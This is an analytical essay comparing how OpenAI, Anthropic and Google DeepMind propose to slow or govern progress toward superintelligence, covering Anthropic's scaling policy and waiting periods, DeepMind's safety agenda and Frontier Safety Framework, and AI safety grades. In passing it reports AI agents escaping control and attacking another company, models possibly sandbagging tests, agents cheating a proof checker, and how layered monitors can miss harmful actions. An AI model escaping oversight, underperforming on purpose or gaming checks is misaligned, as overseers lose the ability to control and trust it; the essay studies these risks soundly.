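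It is reasonable to agree on a measure before debating where to set the limit. OpenAI published its own scores instead of waiting for others to go first, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, and Anthropic has since shared information about its own progress. OpenAI could go further before any treaty by naming a perplexity score and promising not to pass it as long as Anthropic and Google made the same promise and let outsiders check. OpenAI would lose nothing if they refused, and an agreement would give the proposal its first actual limit.

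An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese developers, and Pachocki wants cooperation abroad as well as at home. He doesn't expect to have much time to arrange it, and now warns that breakthroughs in training could come within months. If he is right, the companies would need a numerical limit, a common test and someone to judge compliance before most governments could draft a law.

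## Anthropic's plan: build at the frontier and slow its pace

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. OpenAI has not put a number on the limits it proposes. Anthropic is also trying to stay at the front of the field it wants to slow down, and it has a theory of why one company should do both.

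### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026) that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it. He therefore thinks a careful company at the frontier can make everyone's models safer. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, attract talented people who care about safety, and give the public better information about the risks. Amodei calls this the "race to the top".

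He thinks it works largely through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices, so this is hard to check, but safety frameworks seem to fit the pattern. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed three months later. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

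Amodei concedes that the strategy involves "a real tension". The leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still lead on safety. Amodei says only that the effect is weaker from there, so the case for staying in front depends on how much weaker it is, which nobody has measured.

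*The Checklist* (2024), by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, is an early version of the plan. It lists what has to happen before AI takes over the research. Most of the work falls in a preparatory period, and one task is to keep up with the frontier. If Anthropic ran short of compute or botched a major training run, its safety researchers would lose access to the models they most need to study.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires

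Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present filters, access controls and security | Neither using the product nor stealing the weights makes individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
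| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same, even against well-funded teams |
| Has enough access and skill to sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
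| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt unusually ambitious security projects, and publish externally reviewed reports | Safety from state-backed thieves, from the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and from the models themselves |

The last threshold matters most for superintelligence. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Suppose more compute and better algorithms normally make AI nine times more advanced each year, by a combined measure. At double the speed, AI would make two years' progress in one and become 81 times more advanced.

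Anthropic may be close to this point. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

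Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development can continue. They need approval only when their argument relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. That approval must come from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding.

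Anthropic will not promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic promises that if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and no rival is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were four months ahead and the safety work would take nine, it would be free to continue after about four months, although the policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This looks like a version of the AI Futures Project's Plan C, "burn the lead".

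Such a delay would probably be short. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*. A longer slowdown therefore needs rivals to slow down too, which Amodei is trying to bring about with his essays.

### Why slow down now?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asks developers to improve their models more slowly without stopping. His first reason is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second is that the Hugging Face attack made him worry that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He warns other companies against treating the attack as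 OpenAI's problem alone, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

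This is a good answer to the question of what alignment researchers would have done in 2023, but it is less convincing about everyone else. Governments could have used the time to develop ways of checking chips, which will take a crash programme, according to Plan A, and none of that work needed a more capable model. The argument could also be used to put off a slowdown indefinitely, because researchers will learn more from next year's models than from today's. Amodei needs some reason to think that today's models are capable enough to learn from and that slowing now is still early enough to be safe.

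### Three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

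Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. It reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving a METR team this kind of access in October and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise in how tests can mislead and must not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies. METR discloses this arrangement, and also that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges adds that the comparison with a bank regulator fails because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

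METR's first results support both sides. METR reported that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, a finding that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Although Anthropic had a legitimate reason, to avoid helping other developers speed up, outsiders still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Embedded evaluators can make it harder for a company to mislead the public, but they can't stop a training run.

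In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to slow down. In the third step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. The steps can happen out of order, and some may be much harder than others.

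### Five principles for a law

Part 2, published on 30 November, turns the second step into an outline for legislation. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
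3. Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
4. A waiting period limits how quickly AI can improve AI.
5. A model that reaches certain capability thresholds can't go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block internal work fills the gap that the OpenAI escapes exposed, but the principles don't specify how much safety is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. For now, he would rather limit how much compute companies can use for AI research. Inspectors can measure compute, whereas a company and a regulator could argue for months over whether a model's safeguards were adequate for its abilities.

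### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with no human involvement. He thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should do it. But AI has helped with routine parts of AI development for years, so a law needs a way to distinguish acceptable help from a runaway process.

His answer is to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities can help to improve later ones. An agency could extend that wait substantially. Research would continue with older models in the meantime.

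Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The company may lengthen it, and staff can use a new model for safety and security work from the start. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 partly to pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

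To see how much difference a wait might make over a year, suppose each new generation of model would take researchers six months to build without AI. The present model lets them work twice as fast as they would without AI, the next three times as fast, the one after that four times as fast, and so on. Suppose also that every part of the work speeds up equally and that months have 30 days.

With no wait, the first new generation arrives after three months and the second 60 days later. With a 60-day wait, the company has to start on the second generation with its old model. In 60 days at double speed, it completes four of the six months' work. It then switches to the new model and finishes the rest in 20 days. The second generation therefore takes 80 days instead of 60, a delay of only 20 days.

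| Wait | New generations after 12 months | Sixth generation arrives | Research speed at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Month 9.6 | 11 times the unaided speed |
| 14 days | 8 | Month 10.1 | 9 times |
| 60 days | 6 | Month 11.6 | 6 times |
| 90 days | 5 | Month 12.4 | 5 times |

The effect grows as research speeds up. Without a wait, the ninth generation takes 18 days to build. With a 60-day wait, the company ends the year using a model two generations older than its newest one. Research still accelerates in every row, because the wait weakens the feedback from each model to the next but doesn't remove it.

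The example leaves out a lot. Training runs take time however clever the researchers are, which would slow progress in every row. Nobody knows whether each generation would add as much speed as the last.

### Are the waits long enough?

More detailed estimates also suggest modest delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays exceed the waits because they build up over several generations of models, but they stay small because the older models are only slightly behind the newest ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their agreement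 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

By these numbers, Amodei's proposal falls short of the extra year or two he wanted, since 126 days is about a third of a year. An agency could close the gap by making the wait much longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He wants AI development to stop, and had compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that analogy, Amodei's September proposal slowed the car from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading Part 2, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Lifland is less critical, arguing that even a short wait lets Anthropic practise a technique that might later matter a great deal.

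A company could also weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps, so that no version is "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong user annawang (2026) proposes that developers compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. Before testing a version, they would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of its exact weights, which would start the wait and prevent them from swapping in a different model later. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90.

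Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who moved earlier. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay also had a real benefit, since it gave staff time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's own systems, though that number is alarming for a company that had already been building at the frontier for years.

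### Why not stop?

Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument depends mostly on that last belief. If MIRI is right about alignment, a democratic company's superintelligence would be about as deadly as an authoritarian one's, and the cures would never arrive. Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind. His promise would be much more credible if Anthropic published a list of results that would make it stop.

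Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate Plan A or a longer halt. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei relies much less on international agreement. He seems to expect that careful companies and domestic law can handle most of the risk, which is plausible only if alignment is fairly easy.

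### Export controls and China

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He backs three bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz. The controls help make the slowdown possible, because American companies can wait only while China is behind.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One answer, given in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is sabotage. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to give it that advantage, when Amodei warns that AI could escape human control.

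The effect on cooperation is uncertain. Chinese leaders may see little point in a safety agreement with a country that is trying to keep them permanently behind. Or they may want a deal more if they conclude they can't catch up, as Kokotajlo suggests. The two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents while export controls were in force, so some cooperation is possible. But letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a much bigger concession for China than a hotline.

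### Do the rules favour incumbents?

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all companies equally keeps the leader in front. Amodei himself says that an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not lose their commercial position.

Some details count against this suspicion. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The rules also wouldn't apply to small developers until they neared the frontier.

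The wording of the waiting period could matter more than anyone's motives. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than any existing model's, the wait falls mainly on the leader, and rivals can use it to catch up. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, a challenger with a sudden breakthrough would also have to wait, even if it was still behind the leader. A challenger would also have to pay for licensed tests and host embedded evaluators with far less revenue than Anthropic.

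## Google DeepMind's plan: a technical programme with stated assumptions

Google DeepMind's main plan deals mostly with engineering, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 proposing rules for the whole industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how a developer could try to build AGI without causing severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. It defines AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

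Google DeepMind calls the programme a research agenda with many unsolved problems. Its most useful feature is that it states its assumptions about how AI will develop, so readers can work out which parts would fail if an assumption were wrong.

### Five assumptions

| Assumption | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's broad approach, in which systems learn from large amounts of compute and data | Safety methods have to fit the way companies already train models |
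| AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level | People can't supervise the strongest systems unaided, so AI has to help |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Developers need methods they can start using at short notice |
| AI that automates research could speed up its own development | Safety research has to speed up too, with AI doing more of the work |
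| Abilities grow without large jumps as compute and research effort grow | Developers can test their methods as they go and leave the most distant dangers for later |

If the first assumption is wrong because progress stalls, the danger decreases and the mistake does little harm. But if a very different kind of AI replaces today's, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

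Being ready at short notice also has a drawback, because it favours methods that work fairly well soon over methods that might give stronger guarantees later, such as mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind thinks the slower research is worth funding but leaves it out of the programme.

They support the fourth assumption with a simple growth model:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−β</sup>*I*<sup>λ</sup>

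Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *I* is the research effort going into it, and *θ* is a constant. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means that extra effort helps more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and the outcome depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

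Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 1.2, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. The model then predicts infinite efficiency in just under four years, so something it leaves out must slow progress before then. If *r* is 0.83, the second doubling takes 6.8 months and the third 7.6, and progress gradually slows.

The evidence doesn't settle which case is right. A 2024 study that Shah and colleagues cite estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Its median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and the arrival of new chips, which makes it underestimate growth. Shah and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers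 should prepare for a runaway acceleration without counting on one.

The fifth assumption concerns jumps relative to compute and research effort, not time. If automation multiplied research effort by ten, a year's progress might take five weeks. The assumption would still hold, but people would have only five weeks to notice a problem and fix it. Testing as they go therefore helps developers only if safety research speeds up about as much as capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect this at first, because both kinds of research involve similar tasks, such as running experiments. They admit that nobody can predict which would benefit more later.

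### Keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors

Google DeepMind identifies four kinds of risk, and its programme covers two of them. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. The programme leaves out honest mistakes by AI, which ordinary safety engineering should reduce, and "structural" risks, which arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact.

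If tests showed that a new model could help criminals attack power grids, the developer would train it to refuse such requests, watch for users trying to get around the refusals, and perhaps give the full version only to approved security teams. It would also limit how many employees could access the model's weights on their own. The security teams could use the model to repair the grids' software, so that an attacker who eventually got a similar model would find fewer weaknesses.

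A separate team would then try to break these protections. Criminals may put in far more effort than the testers, so the testers would get advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections.

These measures protect the public only if other developers adopt similar ones. If one company blocks an attacker but a competitor with an equally capable model doesn't, the attacker can switch to the competitor's model.

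### Two defences against a misaligned model

The first line of defence is to train the model to have the right goals. Training needs someone to judge the model's answers, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than its judges. Shah and colleagues want AI to help with the judging, an approach they call amplified oversight. For example, a developer could ask one copy of a model to write a program and reward another copy for explaining the program's flaws to a human judge. The judge could then understand a flaw they might never have found alone.

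Good judgments on the training examples don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, so developers would also search for situations where the model fails and train it on those.

The second line of defence assumes that training may have failed. The developer treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, restricting its access and checking its work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day. A monitor that uses little compute might send the most suspicious 10,000 to a stronger AI system, which might send 50 to human staff. This makes supervision practical, but it relies heavily on the first monitor, because neither the stronger system nor the staff will see the harmful actions it misses.

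Developers would eventually combine the evidence into a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a safety case could make:

| Argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | It stops working as models improve |
| The developer would catch harmful actions in time | AI monitors might themselves be misaligned and fail to report them |
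| The training rewarded the right goals | The model may behave differently in new situations |
| Researchers understand the model well enough to know that it is safe | Nobody is close to this level of understanding |

In April 2025, Google DeepMind already expected the first argument to stop applying soon. It has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company, so more now depends on arguments that researchers have not yet made convincing.

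### The 2026 report on superintelligence

The 2025 paper leaves the new dangers of superintelligence to later research. In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the paper's authors published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might reach superintelligence, and has since updated it. The report uses different definitions from the 2025 paper. It counts an AI as AGI if it matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, an AI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it perhaps ten times faster.

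They describe four routes between the two, which could operate at the same time:

| Route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| More compute, more data and larger models | Whether greater scale keeps producing new abilities |
| New kinds of AI | Breakthroughs are very hard to predict |
| Large groups of AGIs working together | How much more capable a group is than its members |
| AI that improves AI | Whether progress explodes or fizzles out |

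The report gives no firm date for superintelligence, but finds that the possibility of reaching it "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". It estimates that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the useful compute for AI by about ten each year. If that lasted for a decade, useful compute would grow ten-billion-fold. Even if no single AI system ever became much smarter than a person, companies could run enormous numbers of such systems.

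Seven obstacles could slow this down:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- Money, energy or chips may run short.
- Today's neural networks may not be enough.
- Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- AI trained on human ideas may struggle to form new ones.
- Nobody may be able to test general abilities far beyond the human level.
- Governments or companies may deliberately slow down.

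Genewein and colleagues doubt that the fourth would matter much by itself. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But if AI could do the research, a little over a year of growth in useful compute would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost.

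The testing problem is more serious for Google DeepMind's own safety plan. In one reported experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove difficult theorems for a simulated conference. One found a way to cheat using a bug in the automatic proof checker, and the method spread quickly through the group. Some of the others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The result is encouraging for amplified oversight because some agents reported others, but it also shows that a report achieves little unless a person or another system can act on it.

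The 2026 report keeps most of the earlier assumptions, including uncertain timelines and possible acceleration. It expresses less confidence that current methods will be enough, noting a fairly broad consensus that they won't reach AGI without additions such as continual learning. But it says developers might add the missing pieces gradually, without starting again.

The prospect of superintelligent groups is a bigger challenge to the misuse plan, which assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in a few large models that their developers control. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail if those abilities came from combining parts that anyone could reproduce. The 2026 report describes such combinations as one of the main routes to superintelligence, so restricting access to individual models may not be enough.

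The report also assumes that researchers will solve alignment well enough, while warning that this is "by no means a given". That is a fair way to study the speed of progress, but it leaves out the alignment plan that the earlier paper postponed, and alignment is the hardest part of the transition.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns parts of the programme into company policy. Version 3.1, from April, was still the latest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. It has five "critical" capability thresholds:

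| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps attackers cause severe harm |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |
| AI research, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
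| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

The framework also has two lower "tracked" thresholds, one for weapons that could cause less severe harm and one for models that are good at stealth and at understanding their own situation. For the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, Google recommends security that can stop insiders and criminal or terrorist groups, but not necessarily governments.

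Google's automation threshold is stricter than Anthropic's on cost, because Anthropic's allows for up to five times the researchers' cost. A model that did the same work for three times the price could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's, although it could speed up progress just as much.

The rules for models that cross a threshold leave a lot of room for judgment. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether similar models are already public with few safeguards, on the reasoning that one more would add little danger. But if every company reasoned this way, the first release with few safeguards would lower the standard for all of them.

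Google's requirements also leave a gap before release. If a model crosses one of the AI research thresholds, Google must reduce the risk before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways, but to continue developing it, Google only needs to judge that the weights are secure enough. Secure weights would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because nobody stole the models involved.

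*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on Google's own judgment.

On 30 September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access programme called Fairwind, independent testing, and the possibility that the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

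### What Hassabis wants from governments

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has addressed some of the political questions that the technical plan leaves out. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he argued that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology and called for an American-led standards body and international cooperation on safety.

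Demis Hassabis models his proposed AI watchdog on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, with funding from the industry and supervision by a government agency. At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with the watchdog up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

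Such a body could probably start work sooner than a new government regulator, and it would give competitors a place to agree on when to slow down. But a check 30 days before release comes late if the developer has spent months using the model to build its successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses that problem more directly. A voluntary American body would also have little power over companies that refused to take part, or over developers in China.

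Hassabis has since supported a slower pace. He said of Amodei's September essay that the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). On 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the importance of governing AI (IT之家, *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*, 2026). Neither statement commits Google DeepMind to a particular limit.

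His own researchers are less hopeful about international coordination. Genewein and colleagues call harmonised global standards "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".

### How far the plan goes

The programme is a detailed guide for a developer and is unusually open about its weaknesses. However, it lacks two of the four parts needed in a plan for the whole transition: outside enforcement and an endpoint.

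Shah and colleagues acknowledge the first gap and write that governance is at least as important as the technical work. Governments would have to make careless developers adopt the same protections. They would also have to deal with the structural risks, such as the gradual handover of authority to AI that Mowshowitz expects even if developers solve alignment.

The second gap arises because the methods are meant to be temporary. The authors think amplified oversight could work on systems moderately more capable than their supervisors, but they don't claim it would work on superintelligence. They hope that by the time superintelligence is built, aligned AI systems will be better than people at aligning the next generation, and they call using AI systems this way bootstrapping.

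Developers can rely on a model to help align its successor only if the first line of defence, training, has worked. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from stealing its own weights, but it can't make the model do its best work on alignment, and people may not be able to tell good alignment research from subtle sabotage. If a developer finds that training has failed and it is relying on monitoring alone, it has a good reason not to build anything stronger, but the programme doesn't include a rule that would make it stop.

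## The charge that developers have no credible plan

Some other developers, like Google DeepMind, have no rule that would make them stop. Some critics go further and say that AI companies have no credible plan for superintelligence. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls their lack of progress towards such a plan "scandalous" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading AI companies on safety.

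The charge comes in at least four versions:

- A developer has no written plan for superintelligence.
- It has a plan, but leaves the hardest part, aligning superintelligence, to future AI systems.
- It has a plan, but is free to drop any part of it.
- It profits from the technology, so nobody should trust it to write the plan.

Some of these criticisms can apply to a developer when the others don't. For example, a company might publish an excellent method for aligning superintelligence and still be free to ignore it. Legislation could require the company to follow its plan, but it can't supply a method that nobody has found.

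### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the latest edition of the Index, Summer 2026, which was published in July. The experts include Krueger, Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. The Future of Life Institute gave them evidence it had collected up to 3 June, including company policies, research papers and news reports. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The experts weighed the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

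The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for AI that matches or exceeds people, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The earlier marks come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025.

| Company | Existential safety, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
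|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | C |
| Meta | F | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The rise from D to D+ is weak evidence of progress. The panel gained a member between the two editions, and a tiny shift in an average score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's overall grade, for example, fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28.

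The reviewers gave the three leading companies higher marks for their research and their support for other researchers, but found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of them. None of the nine companies has published a numerical limit on the chance that alignment or control will fail.

This verdict applies to Google DeepMind even though the reviewers' evidence included a summary of its long technical paper. The institute was looking for an explanation of how a company will ensure that AGI stays aligned or under control, and a research agenda full of unsolved problems can't provide one.

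The simplest version of the charge applies to most of the other companies. The Future of Life Institute found no public strategy for existential risk at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai says it has an internal strategy.

The grades warrant some caution. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its statement calling for the ban. This indicator affects the overall grade but not the one for existential safety. Some reviewers also set a standard that hardly any AI company could meet. One considers alignment inadequate as a main safety strategy because some of the worst harms so far came from models that were too agreeable or obedient to their users.

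The Index also depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a company with a good confidential plan could look much like a company with none. Its evidence predates the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's essays on pacing and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, so the next edition's findings could differ.

Other current ratings don't settle whether developers have a credible plan. SaferAI, a non-profit, updated its ranking of companies' safety frameworks in July 2026, but the ranking isn't fully independent of the Index, which borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a newer tracker, which compares how leading models behave as agents, found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. But a company whose current model behaves well may still have no plan for its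 successors.

### Leaving the problem to AI

The AI Futures Project thinks the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" because companies have convinced themselves that they can work out how to control superintelligence as they go. It adds that even aligned superintelligences could give the few people who control them ways to take over the world. The group's best guess is that the chief executives understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because each thinks a rival would be worse.

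But its own Plan A also leaves much of the alignment work to AI. The important difference is that governments would hold AI at a fixed level while the work went on. None of the three leading developers has promised to wait for as long as the work takes. So the objection to the developers' approach is more that they might build the next model before the work was finished than that AI would do the work.

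### Should companies set their own pace?

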